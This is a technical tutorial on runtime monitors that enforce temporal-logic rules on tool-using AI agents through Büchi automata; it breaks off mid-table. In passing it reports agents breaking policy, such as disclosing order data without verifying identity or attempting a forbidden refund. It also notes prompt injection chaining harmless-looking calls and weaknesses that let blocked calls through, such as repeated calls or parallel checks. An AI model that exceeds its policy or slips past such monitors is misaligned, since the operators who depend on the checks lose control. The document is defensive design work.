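# Enforcing temporal rules on tool-using language agents with Büchi automata

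## Agents, tool calls and rules about order

A language agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tools, which are functions outside the model that search a mailbox, open a file, issue a refund or send a message. Some rules for an agent apply to single calls, such as "never delete a customer's account", and others apply to the order of calls, such as "confirm who the customer is before opening an order". One way to enforce an ordering rule is to write it as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. The formula is then translated into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences. Before each call, a monitor, a program outside the model, uses the automaton to decide whether the call may run.

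### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model emits a structured request, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this cycle in four steps. "Infer" prompts the model and takes its output. "Invoke" extracts a tool call from that output, with the tool's name and arguments. "Execute" runs the tool, which may change stored data. "Feedback" appends the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces only text for the user, with no tool call.

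A monitor can check a tool call after the agent invokes it, when the arguments are known, but before the tool executes and has any effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, computes the state that would result from running it, and applies the policy to that state. If the policy forbids the state, the monitor discards it and returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the computed state becomes the current one. A blocked call is therefore not added to the history that the monitor uses to judge the next call.

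Existing products already have a place to add such a check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach their own commands to a hook that runs before a tool call and can block it.

### Why checking each call alone fails

Suppose a company runs a mail assistant. The assistant may read confidential records, such as the salary file, to answer staff questions. It may also write to people outside the company to reply to customers. But once it has read a confidential record, it may not send mail outside the company unless a manager approves first.

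A checker that looks at each call by itself gives the same answer to the same call whatever came before. It has to allow both the read and the outside mail, since each is fine on its own, so it also allows the read followed by the mail. It can block that sequence only by refusing one of the two calls every time, and then the assistant can no longer do its job. A more sophisticated test of single calls would not help, because the checker would still have no record of earlier calls.

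Computer security researchers studied this problem long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider used "no Send after FileRead" as his first example of a policy that a monitor can enforce. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Schneider also explained that a monitor cannot enforce a ban on leaks exactly, because whether information flows depends partly on what the program would have done in other executions, which the monitor cannot observe. Monitors that aim to control information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule instead. The mail assistant's rule is also stricter than a ban on leaks, since once the assistant has read the salary file, the rule blocks a lunch invitation to a supplier as well as an email that reveals salaries.

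*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that attackers can hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads, and so lead it through calls that look harmless one by one but do damage together. An agent can also break a rule about order without any malicious input. Kamath and colleagues describe a customer-service test in which the policy required the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. The test used a guardrail called DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges the agent's output against written policies. The user gave an order number, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking the user's identity. Looking up orders was part of the agent's job, and this call was wrong only because of its place in the sequence. Policies on single requests cannot state conditions on order and history,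 so *VIGIL* (2026) uses a policy language that keeps the shape of an access-control rule but adds temporal forms for these conditions.

### Events, letters and traces

An event is one entry in the record of what the agent did: a tool call or, where the log keeps them separately, a tool result. Real entries carry a lot of detail. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking agents against temporal rules, store the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. An LTL formula in its basic form has access to none of this directly. It contains propositions, which are statements about one event that are either true or false. The mail rule needs three of them:

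- *r*: the agent reads a confidential record;
- *s*: the agent sends mail outside the company;
- *a*: a manager's approval arrives.

An event's letter is the set of propositions that are true at that event. Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible letters, from the empty set ∅ to {*r*, *s*, *a*}. Very different calls can share a letter. For example, listing the inbox and checking the calendar both have the letter ∅, so they are equivalent under the rule. A component called the labeller decides which propositions are true at each event, and the examples here assume its decisions are correct.

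A trace is the sequence of events in a session. Labelling turns it into a sequence of letters σ₁σ₂σ₃…, and after *k* events a monitor has seen the prefix of length *k*, σ₁…σₖ. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that conventional LTL is about infinite traces because it describes reactive systems, whose executions typically never end, although an observer only ever has a finite prefix. An agent's session does end, and a variant called LTLf covers finite traces. Under ordinary LTL, we can treat a finished session as continuing forever with empty letters.

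### The operators

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for the verification of programs in 1977. A formula is true or false at a position in a trace. A bare proposition *p* is true at position *k* if *p* belongs to the letter σₖ. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual logical meanings, so *r* → φ is true wherever *r* is false. Five temporal operators do the rest:

| Formula | Name | True at position *k* when |
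|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at *k* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some *j* ≥ *k* |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every *j* ≥ *k* |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some *j* ≥ *k*, and φ is true at every *i* with *k* ≤ *i* < *j* |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at *k*, or G φ is true at *k* |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. The present position counts in every operator except X. (Readers who turn to Bollig will find a strict until there, which looks only at later positions; he derives the usual operators from it.)

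U is the strong until. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out, φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point in the trace. The weak until, W, drops that requirement, so φ W ψ also holds if ψ never comes true but φ holds forever. Neither operator requires φ to become false when ψ comes true.

The mail rule in LTL is

G(*r* → (¬*s* W *a*)).

The inner part, ¬*s* W *a*, means that no outside mail goes out before an approval, and if no approval ever comes, none goes out at all. The arrow attaches this condition to confidential reads, and G applies it at every position. The formula is also more specific than the English sentence. An approval that arrived before the read does not count. One approval covers all the reads before it, and after it the agent may send any number of outside mails until it reads another confidential record. A company might well want a stricter rule, such as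 one approval per mail, which would need a different formula.

The rule would be much stricter with U in place of W, because every confidential read would need a later approval, even if the agent never wrote to anybody. If an employee asked what she earns, got the answer and logged off, the agent would have violated the rule.

People do confuse U with W. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how students and researchers understand LTL. On questions that asked whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, 29 answers from a class of 57 students treated U as if it were W. So did nine answers from 11 students who reasoned aloud, and two from 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL, each of whom saw only a few of the questions. Participants did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and 47% of the students' translations from English into LTL were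 wrong, as were 28% of the researchers'. The most common translation error involved G, usually leaving it out. Without its G, the formula for the mail rule would constrain the agent only if the very first event were a confidential read.

### The rule on two traces

To evaluate W by hand it helps to unfold it one step at a time:

φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

Either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the whole formula is true again at the next position. U obeys the same equation. The two operators differ only on traces where ψ never becomes true, so unfolding the equation finitely many times cannot distinguish them. The formula is easiest to evaluate by starting at the quiet end of the trace and working backwards.

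In the first trace, the agent waits for approval. The log records the manager's answer as a separate event and omits other results to keep the example short.

| Position | Event | Letter | ¬*s* W *a* | *r* → (¬*s* W *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent lists the inbox | ∅ | true | true |
| 2 | agent opens the salary file | {*r*} | true | true |
| 3 | agent asks a manager for approval | ∅ | true | true |
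| 4 | approval arrives | {*a*} | true | true |
| 5 | agent mails an outside accountant | {*s*} | false | true |
| 6 onwards | nothing further | ∅ | true | true |

No outside mail is sent from position 6 on, so ¬*s* holds at all of those positions and the weak until is true. At position 5 the weak until is false, because *s* is true there and *a* is not. At position 4 the approval makes it true, whatever follows. At positions 3, 2 and 1 it is true because no mail goes out and it is true at the next position. The implication still holds at position 5, because *r* is false there. The last column is therefore true at every position, so G is true at position 1 and the trace satisfies the rule.

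In the second trace, the agent asks for approval but does not wait for the answer. The events are the same as in the first trace, but the fourth and fifth are swapped.

| Position | Event | Letter | ¬*s* W *a* | *r* → (¬*s* W *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent lists the inbox | ∅ | false | true |
| 2 | agent opens the salary file | {*r*} | false | false |
| 3 | agent asks a manager for approval | ∅ | false | true |
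| 4 | agent mails an outside accountant | {*s*} | false | true |
| 5 | approval arrives | {*a*} | true | true |
| 6 onwards | nothing further | ∅ | true | true |

The weak until is true at position 5 and false at position 4, where mail goes out without approval. It is also false at position 3, because there is no approval yet and it is false at the next position. The same reasoning makes it false at positions 2 and 1. Since *r* is true at position 2, the implication fails there, so G fails and the trace violates the rule.

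The formula fails at position 2, but the agent did nothing wrong until position 4, when it sent the mail. After three events, the session could still have satisfied or violated the formula. After the fourth, no later event can make the session satisfy it, so the approval at position 5 comes too late. If a monitor had blocked the mail when the agent proposed it, the prefix would have stayed at ∅{*r*}∅. The approval would then have been the fourth event and a second attempt at the mail the fifth, which is the first trace.

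### Telling, detecting and blocking

The easiest way to apply a rule is to put it in the model's prompt, and a capable model will mostly follow it. Kamath and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a retail agent whose system prompt stated that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, and the model attempted the PayPal refund. That rule is about stored data more than order, but prompted rules about order have the same weakness. Across their tests, conformance to the tool-use policies without any enforcement was 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but any remaining failures may be the ones an attacker is looking for.

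Detection means evaluating the rule on the record of what the agent did. Elkoussy and Perez do this offline, checking a completed trace against a set of weighted constraints and computing a compliance score for comparing or training models. Detection can also run live. The monitors in Bollig check each event as it occurs and return "true", "false" or, if the prefix does not yet determine the answer, "?". Either way, detection alone finds the outside mail only after it has been sent, which is enough for an audit but does not keep salaries private.

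Enforcement runs the same evaluation before the call. Elkoussy and Perez's online mode appends the proposed call to the prefix and lets it run only if this would not definitively violate any enforceable constraint. A prefix cannot definitively violate a constraint that requires some future event, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", so Elkoussy and Perez leave such constraints to the offline check.

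Blocking a call does not always enforce the rule, however. One of their settings, block-and-warn, stops a violating call the first time but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. In the second trace above, the agent could have completed the send by repeating the call. A block can also depend on a language model's judgement. Anthropic recommends hooks in Claude Code for actions that should always happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose", but it also offers hooks that stand between the request and the tool and have a Claude model evaluate the condition. An automaton that reads the letters always gives the same answer for the same prefix and proposed letter, whether or not the agent's prompt mentions the rule. Mentioning the rule is still sensible, since an agent given the rule should attempt fewer calls that violate it.

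## Turning a temporal rule into a Büchi automaton

When we evaluated the mail rule by hand, we started at the quiet end of a trace and worked backwards. A monitor has to work forwards, because it must decide on each call before the rest of the session happens. A Büchi automaton also reads the trace forwards, one letter per event, and its state after each event records everything about the past that still matters to the rule.

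### The definition

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton has five parts:

- an alphabet Σ, which here is the set of all possible letters;
- a finite set *Q* of states;
- a set *Q*₀ ⊆ *Q* of initial states;
- a transition relation Δ, a set of triples (*q*, σ, *q*′), each of which lets the automaton move from state *q* to state *q*′ when it reads the letter σ;
- a set *A* ⊆ *Q* of accepting states.

A run on the trace σ₁σ₂σ₃… is an infinite sequence of states *q*₀*q*₁*q*₂… that begins in an initial state and follows the transition relation, so that (*q*ₖ₋₁, σₖ, *q*ₖ) is in Δ for every *k* ≥ 1. Thus *q*ₖ is the state after *k* events. A run is accepting if it visits some accepting state infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one run on that trace is accepting. An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects based on its state when the input ends, but an infinite trace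 has no end, so acceptance depends instead on which states the run visits infinitely often.

"Nondeterministic" means that the automaton may have several initial states, or several transitions from one state on the same letter, so one trace can have many runs. A state may also have no transition for some letter. A path that meets that letter in such a state is stuck and does not count as a run. Wolper, in *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas*, recommends thinking of the automaton less as a machine than as a description of a set of sequences. A trace belongs to the set if we can label its positions with states in a way that fits the definition. Some texts, Bollig among them, allow only one initial state. This restriction does not change which sets of traces an automaton can describe, since we can add a new initial state and give it copies of all the transitions that leave the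 old ones.

Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, avoids listing every letter separately by labelling each edge with a Boolean formula that stands for all the letters that make it true. The mail rule has three propositions, so an edge labelled ¬*r* covers four letters.

### Every payment gets a log entry

Suppose an agent can make payments, and the company wants each payment to be logged eventually. Let *p* be true when a call makes a payment and *l* when an event writes a log entry. The rule is G(*p* → F *l*), and an automaton for it needs two states. It starts in the state where no payment is waiting for a log entry, which is the only accepting state.

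| State | Letter satisfies | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | ¬*p* ∨ *l* | nothing owed |
| nothing owed | *p* ∧ ¬*l* | log owed |
| log owed | *l* | nothing owed |
| log owed | ¬*l* | log owed |

If the agent pays, looks something up, writes the log entry and stops, the trace is {*p*}∅{*l*}∅∅∅…. The run moves to "log owed" at the payment, returns to "nothing owed" at the log entry and stays there, so the automaton accepts. If the agent pays but never writes the entry, the run stays in "log owed" forever and the automaton rejects. In general, the run stays in "log owed" forever exactly when some payment has no log entry at or after it, and those are the traces that violate the formula.

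The formula does not require a separate log entry for each payment. After three payments in a row, a single log entry returns the automaton to the "nothing owed" state, because F *l* was true at all three positions. A company that wants one entry per payment needs another rule. No finite automaton can count an unlimited number of unlogged payments, so that rule would have to cap the number or use separate propositions for particular payments.

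Both states have a transition for every letter, so this automaton never gets stuck, and a monitor never blocks a call under the payment rule.

### From formula to automaton

We found this automaton by thinking about the rule, but a mechanical method works for every LTL formula. Each state is a set of obligations, which are formulas that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The version by Gerth, Peled and colleagues, in *Simple On-the-fly Automatic Verification of Linear Temporal Logic*, builds the states one at a time, as they are needed.

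The method first rewrites the formula so that negation stands only directly in front of propositions. In the payment rule, *p* → F *l* becomes ¬*p* ∨ F *l*. After that, it unfolds every obligation by one step, as we did with W for the mail rule:

| Obligation | Ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | φ now and ψ now |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ now, or ψ now |
| X φ | φ at the next event |
| φ U ψ | ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ at the next event |
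| φ W ψ | ψ now, or φ now and φ W ψ at the next event |
| F φ | φ now, or F φ at the next event |
| G φ | φ now and G φ at the next event |

The algorithm of Gerth and colleagues keeps three lists for each node of the graph it builds. "New" holds the obligations not yet processed, "Old" those already processed, and "Next" those for the following event. The algorithm takes a formula out of New and applies the table. Wherever the table has an "or", the node splits into two copies, one for each way of meeting the obligation. If a copy contains both a proposition and its negation, no letter can match it, so the algorithm discards it. Once New is empty, the propositions and negated propositions in Old determine which letters fit the node, and the formulas in Next become the New list of its successor. If a finished node has the same Old and Next as an earlier one, the algorithm reuses the earlier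 node. A formula has only finitely many subformulas, so the algorithm must stop.

For the payment rule, write Γ for G(¬*p* ∨ F *l*). The algorithm starts with Γ as the only obligation. Γ requires ¬*p* ∨ F *l* now and Γ again at the next event, and there are three ways to arrange that:

- ¬*p* holds now, and Γ remains;
- *l* holds now, which meets F *l* at once, and Γ remains;
- F *l* waits, so both Γ and F *l* remain.

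Only two sets can remain, {Γ} and {Γ, F *l*}, which are the states "nothing owed" and "log owed". (Gerth and colleagues attach the letters to the nodes. If we move the letters to the edges, nodes that leave the same obligations can share a state, as long as they agree on acceptance.) From {Γ, F *l*}, the automaton returns to {Γ} if *l* holds now and otherwise stays where it is.

The result has a few more transitions than the hand-built table, because F *l* can be postponed at any event, even when nobody has paid. On the letter ∅, for example, "nothing owed" leads to itself and also to "log owed". According to Wolper, if two transitions from a state on the same letter lead to sets of obligations and one set contains the other, we can drop the transition to the larger set, provided that the smaller set belongs to every accepting set that the larger one belongs to. Dropping the extra transitions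 here leaves exactly the table above.

### Where the accepting states come from

The construction so far allows a run to postpone F *l* forever. Each step is correct, because "later" is always an option. The transitions cannot rule out such a run because they only relate neighbouring positions, so the acceptance condition must exclude it.

For each subformula φ U ψ, the translation defines one accepting set, which contains the nodes where φ U ψ is not an obligation and the nodes where ψ holds now. F ψ counts as an until because it is the same as true U ψ. Wolper shows why it is enough to visit this set infinitely often. Once φ U ψ becomes an obligation, it reappears at every event until ψ comes true. A run can therefore avoid the set from some point on only if φ U ψ remains an obligation forever and ψ never comes true, which is the case to exclude. In the payment rule, every way of reaching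 {Γ} either did not involve F *l* or met it with *l*, so "nothing owed" is accepting and "log owed" is not.

The weak until (W) gets no accepting set, so automata for U and W can have the same states and transitions and differ only in which states are accepting.

The mail rule, G(*r* → (¬*s* W *a*)), contains no strong until, so every infinite run of its automaton is accepting. The automaton has two states, "free to send" and "approval needed". It moves from the first to the second on a confidential read without a simultaneous approval, and moves back on an approval. "Approval needed" has no transition for a letter that contains *s* but not *a*. The automaton was in that state when the agent in the earlier example mailed the accountant before the approval arrived, so it got stuck at that event.

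A formula with several untils gives a generalized Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ and requires a run to visit each of them infinitely often. Suppose the agent must log every payment and also close every support ticket it opens. If we replaced the two accepting sets with their union, the automaton would accept an agent that logs its payments but leaves a ticket open forever. If we used their intersection, it would reject an agent that always opens the next ticket before logging the last payment, and always makes the next payment before closing that ticket. This agent eventually logs every payment and closes every ticket, but once it starts, it always has an unlogged payment or an open ticket, so its run can't visit the intersection infinitely often.

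The standard solution adds a counter. In Wolper's version, each state has a number from 1 to *m*. The number stays at *i* until the run passes through a state in *A*ᵢ, then moves to *i* + 1, or from *m* back to 1. The accepting states are the members of *A*₁ with the number 1. A run can visit those infinitely often only if the number keeps cycling, which requires the run to visit every set in each cycle. The counter multiplies the number of states by at most *m*, and often by less. For "*a* infinitely often and *b* infinitely often", Spot gives two states for a generalized automaton and three for the smallest plain one.

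### How large the automaton can get

Each state is a set of subformulas, and a formula with *n* subformulas has 2ⁿ such sets. Gerth and colleagues therefore give the worst case as 2^O(*n*) states. The counter does not change this bound, since it multiplies the number of states by at most *n*. Wolper credits the direct, single-exponential construction to a 1983 paper he wrote with Moshe Vardi and A. Prasad Sistla and a 1994 paper with Vardi. People already knew from results Büchi published in 1962 that every LTL formula has an automaton, but the translation behind those results is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the size of its output.

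Early versions of the direct construction created a state for every consistent set of subformulas, so they always reached the worst case. The payment rule has five subformulas, not counting "true" and "false", which gives 32 sets to consider, although two states are enough. Building nodes only as they are needed avoids most of this waste.

Some formulas need many states. For example, a rule may require *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ to happen in that order, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ to happen in that order, with no constraint between the two series. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* reports that the smallest automaton for this rule has 16 states.

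Each series has four stages, from "nothing done" to "all three done", and the automaton has to keep track of both series, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 states. Every further independent series would multiply the number of states by four. Duties that follow one another need far fewer states. For the nested formula *p*₁ U (*p*₂ U (… U *p*₈)), Spot's translation program, *ltl2tgba*, produces eight states, according to its manual. Rules for agents tend to be short, and the translation happens once, before the agent starts.

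### Two initial states, two guesses

A stricter rule for the mail assistant allows a session to read confidential records or send mail outside the company, but not both, regardless of order or approval. In LTL this is (G ¬*r*) ∨ (G ¬*s*).

The main operator is "or", so the translation starts by splitting into two copies, one with the obligation G ¬*r* and the other with G ¬*s*. Each obligation requires its condition to hold at the current event and the same obligation to hold at the next, so neither copy produces further states.

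| State | Letter satisfies | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| never reads | ¬*r* | never reads |
| never sends | ¬*s* | never sends |

Both states are initial and accepting. A run starts in one of them and can never move to the other, so each initial state represents a guess about which half of the rule will hold for the whole session. While the agent only lists the inbox, both guesses remain possible. If it then opens the salary file, the run in "never reads" has no valid transition, and only the run in "never sends" continues. If the agent then sends mail outside, no run remains and the trace violates the rule. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one guess is right, so a monitor tracks every state that a run could have reached instead of choosing one in advance.

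A deterministic automaton has one initial state and at most one transition for each state and letter. It would work just as well for this small rule, with three states for "both halves possible", "only the first" and "only the second". The difference in size grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a company has ten databases about its customers, and each session must leave at least one unread so that no session can assemble a full profile. A deterministic automaton must record which databases are still unread, and ten databases have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. The nondeterministic automaton needs one state per database, plus another if we want a single initial state. For *N* alternatives, Spot's manual gives *N* + 1 states for the nondeterministic automaton and 2^*N* − 1 for the deterministic one.

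Some rules have no deterministic Büchi automaton of any size. One example is F G ¬*t*, "at some point the agent stops calling tools for good", where *t* is true when the agent calls a tool. A nondeterministic automaton for this rule needs two states. It stays in the first until it guesses that the last tool call has already happened, then moves to the second, which is accepting and where it can remain only while *t* is false.

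Suppose, for contradiction, that a deterministic automaton could do this. It must accept ∅∅∅…, so it reaches an accepting state after finitely many empty letters. If we then insert one {*t*} and continue with empty letters, the trace still satisfies the rule, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever gives a trace with infinitely many tool calls. Its only run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a trace that violates the rule.

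Deterministic automata exist for such rules if we allow more complicated acceptance conditions. The *ltl2dstar documentation (v.0.5.1)* (Klein, 2007) describes a program that converts Büchi automata into deterministic Rabin automata, whose acceptance conditions specify both states to visit infinitely often and states to visit only finitely often. For a Büchi automaton with *n* states, the result can have up to 2^O(*n* log *n*) states, in addition to the exponential growth from translating the rule into a Büchi automaton.

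### Letters that cannot occur

The alphabet contains every set of propositions, including sets that no real event could produce. For example, if each event is a single tool call, no event can be a call to two different tools, but the translation has no information about this constraint.

Suppose an agent can close customer accounts, and the company wants it to notify both the customer and the compliance team straight afterwards. Let *x* be true for a call that closes an account, *a* for a call that notifies the customer (not an approval, as in the mail rule) and *b* for a call that notifies compliance. Somebody writes

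G(*x* → X(*a* ∧ *b*)).

This requires the very next event after a closure to be both notifications at once. The translation produces an automaton that enters a state "both due" on *x* and can leave it only on a letter that contains both *a* and *b*. No actual event can meet that condition, because the next letter will be {*a*}, {*b*}, {*x*} or ∅. The rule is still satisfiable after *x* in the formal alphabet, where {*a*, *b*}∅∅∅… is a valid continuation. A monitor with this automaton would therefore let the agent close the account and then refuse every further call, including both notifications. Ending the session would not help, because the empty letters that follow also violate the rule.

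The remedy is to add what we know about events to the formula before translating it:

G(¬(*x* ∧ *a*) ∧ ¬(*x* ∧ *b*) ∧ ¬(*a* ∧ *b*)).

With this "one call per step" constraint, the state "both due" would need a letter that contains both *a* and *b*, which the constraint forbids. The translation therefore discards the state, and the automaton keeps only a loop on events other than *x*. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the rule thus means "never close an account", which its author did not intend. A monitor would now block the closure itself, before any harm is done, and the rule's author could correct it to G(*x* → (F *a* ∧ F *b*)), which allows the notifications to come one after the other.

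Experienced users run into the same problem. Dong (2020), in *Question on LTL to buechi automata*, asked Spot's mailing list why an edge in an automaton required an input and an output at the same time, when no element of the trace was ever both. Alexandre Duret-Lutz, Spot's developer, answered that Spot treats propositions like electric signals, any number of which can be on at once. He pointed to an option, documented in the *LTLFILT* manual, that takes a list of propositions and adds a term forbidding any two of them from being true together. Spot's *autfilt* can impose the same restriction on a finished automaton and shorten the edge labels by leaving out checks that the restriction makes unnecessary. Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *On Refinement of Büchi Automata for Explicit Model Checking*, found that using information of this kind leads to smaller automata that are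 easier to understand.

The list must contain only mutually exclusive propositions. Calls to different tools are mutually exclusive as long as the monitor takes calls one at a time, even when the model requests several at once. The propositions *r* and *s* of the mail rule might both be true, since one tool could fetch a salary file and mail it to an outside address in a single call. If we declared them exclusive, the shortening step could reduce the label *s* ∧ ¬*r* to *s*, and the automaton would treat that call as an ordinary outside mail.

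A satisfiability test catches rules that ban a call by accident. For each call *x* that the agent needs, it checks whether the rule, the constraint and F *x* can all be true together. LTLFILT can run this test with its filter for satisfiable formulas. Testing only the rule and the constraint is not enough, because a session that never closes an account satisfies both.

### What Spot does

Spot, a free C++ library with command-line tools and a Python interface, can translate real rules automatically. Version 2.15.1 came out in April 2026. Its licence, the GNU GPL v3, requires anyone who distributes a program linked with Spot to provide that program's source code.

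*LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) describes a translation in three stages. Spot first rewrites the formula into an equivalent one that is easier to translate, for example F(*a* ∨ *b*) in place of F *a* ∨ F *b*. It then builds a generalized Büchi automaton using binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for Boolean formulas. Finally, it simplifies the automaton by removing useless parts and merging states, and converts it to a plain Büchi automaton if the user asks for one. Internally, Spot marks transitions rather than states as accepting, which can make the automaton smaller.

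By default Spot aims for a small automaton. The user can ask for a deterministic one instead, but this is only a preference, and for a rule like F G ¬*t* Spot returns a nondeterministic automaton unless the user also permits other acceptance conditions. The command `ltl2tgba -B 'G(p -> F l)'` requests a Büchi automaton with accepting states for the payment rule. Spot writes its output in a text format called HOA, in which our hand-built automaton looks like this:

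```
HOA: v1
States: 2
Start: 0
AP: 2 "p" "l"
acc-name: Buchi
Acceptance: 1 Inf(0)
--BODY--
State: 0 {0}
[!0 | 1] 0
[0 & !1] 1
State: 1
[1] 0
[!1] 1
--END--
```

State 0 is "nothing owed", and the {0} after it marks it as accepting. The numbers inside square brackets refer to propositions, 0 for *p* and 1 for *l*, and the number after each bracket is the next state. The line `[0 & !1] 1` means that a payment without a log entry leads to state 1, "log owed". A monitor can load such a file at the start of a session and needs no code for handling LTL.

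If the translator had an error, the system would enforce the wrong rule without any visible sign. Spot includes ltlcross, a program for testing translators. Schimpf and Lammich (2014) went further in *Converting Linear-Time Temporal Logic to Generalized Büchi Automata*, formalising the algorithm of Gerth and colleagues in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

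## Tracking the active states and blocking a call

During a session, the monitor keeps the set of all states the automaton could be in. *Efficient Monitoring of ω-languages* (d'Amorim and Roșu, 2005) describes a monitor for ordinary programs that replaces the states in this set with their successors at every event and reports a violation when the set becomes empty. Schneider's security automata update their states in the same way. To enforce a rule on an agent, the monitor computes the new set before a call runs and blocks the call if that set is empty.

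### The algorithm

The set should contain only live states, from which the automaton accepts at least one infinite continuation. A state is live if a path in the automaton's graph leads from it to a cycle that contains an accepting state, because a run can then go round that cycle forever. All other states are dead, and the monitor deletes them before the session starts, a step we will call trimming.

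```
PREPARE(rule)
    (Σ, Q, Q₀, Δ, A) ← Büchi automaton for the rule
    Live ← states in Q with a path to a cycle that contains a state in A
    S ← Q₀ ∩ Live
    if S is empty: refuse to start, since no trace satisfies the rule

CHECK(call)
    σ ← letter that the labeller gives the call
    T ← all q′ in Live with (q, σ, q′) in Δ for some q in S
    if T is empty: block the call and leave S as it is
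    otherwise:     set S to T and let the tool run
```

Finding the live states takes time proportional to the size of the automaton. Tarjan's algorithm divides the states into strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. A component contains an accepting cycle if it has an accepting state and at least one transition that stays inside it. A state is live if it belongs to such a component or has a path to one.

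The procedure assumes that every event is a call the monitor can still refuse, but some events are tool results, which the monitor cannot refuse. If a rule concerns particular customers or files, S contains pairs of a state and a data value, but the update works the same way.

### Reading or sending, but not both

The rule against combining confidential reads with outside mail is (G ¬*r*) ∨ (G ¬*s*). Its automaton has two initial states, "never reads" and "never sends". Each is accepting and has a loop, so both are live and S initially contains both.

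| Proposed call | Letter | Successors | Decision | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list the inbox | ∅ | never reads, never sends | allow | never reads, never sends |
| open the salary file | {*r*} | never sends | allow | never sends |
| mail an outside accountant | {*s*} | none | block | never sends |
| open the pension file | {*r*} | never sends | allow | never sends |
| mail the accountant again | {*s*} | none | block | never sends |

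After these five proposals, the prefix of allowed calls is ∅{*r*}{*r*}. The blocked mail changed nothing, so the agent can keep reading files, but if it proposes the same mail again, the call is blocked again.

A monitor that tracked only the "never reads" state would have blocked the call that read the salary file, although a session that reads files and sends nothing is legal. A call to a single tool that both fetches a salary file and mails it to an outside address has the letter {*r*, *s*}. Neither state has a transition for that letter, so the monitor blocks the call even if it is the first of the session.

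Models often request several calls at once. Suppose an agent requests calls to read the salary file and send the outside mail together, and two copies of CHECK test them at the same time against the starting set. Each copy finds a successor, so both calls run and the session violates the rule. The test and the update of S must therefore form a single step that no other call can interrupt.

### What a non-empty set guarantees

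Write S(*u*) for the set we get by starting with the live initial states and applying the update for each letter of a finite prefix *u*. The central theorem about this set is:

S(*u*) is non-empty exactly when there is an infinite trace *w* such that *uw* satisfies the rule.

For the first direction, suppose that S(*u*) contains a state *q*. By construction, some path from an initial state to *q* reads *u*. Since *q* is live, another path leads from *q* to an accepting state on a cycle. Let *w* be the letters along this second path, followed by the letters around the cycle repeated forever. The two paths and the repeated cycle form a run on *uw* that visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton therefore accepts *uw*, and since it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule, *uw* satisfies the rule.

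For the other direction, suppose that *uw* satisfies the rule, so the automaton has an accepting run *q*₀*q*₁*q*₂… on it. Because the automaton has finitely many states, the run visits some accepting state *f* infinitely often. From any state on the run, we can follow the run to *f* and then to its next visit to *f*, which closes a cycle. Every state on the run is therefore live, and trimming removes none of them. After the *i*th event, the updated set therefore contains *q*ᵢ. If *u* has *k* letters, S(*u*) contains *q*ₖ and is not empty.

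Suppose the monitor has allowed the prefix *u* and the agent proposes a call with the letter σ. The monitor blocks the call exactly when S(*u*σ) is empty. By the theorem, this happens exactly when *u*σ is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of it satisfies the rule. A more permissive monitor would therefore at some point let the agent make a violation inevitable, and a stricter one would block a call after which the agent could still satisfy the rule.

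D'Amorim and Roșu prove the version for detecting violations. Their monitor rejects exactly the minimal bad prefixes, those with no shorter bad prefix inside them, so it reports a violation at the first event that makes it inevitable.

The trace *w* in the theorem can be any sequence of letters, including letters that none of the agent's tools can produce. Limits on which events are possible affect the result only if we add them to the formula, as we did with the "one call per step" constraint. The theorem also assumes that the labels and the translation are correct.

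### Closing the log too early

Only the first direction of the proof depends on trimming, which guarantees a path from *q* to an accepting cycle. An untrimmed monitor therefore never blocks a legal call, but it can allow a call that makes a violation inevitable.

Suppose an agent must write an entry in an audit log, and must not write any entry once it has closed the log. Let *c* be true when a call writes an audit entry and *x* when a call closes the log. The rule is

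F *c* ∧ G(*x* → G ¬*c*).

G includes the present event, so a single call may not both write an entry and close the log. The translation starts with two obligations, F *c* and G(*x* → G ¬*c*), and adds a third, G ¬*c*, when the agent closes the log. This gives four states.

| State | Letter satisfies | Next state |
|---|---|---|
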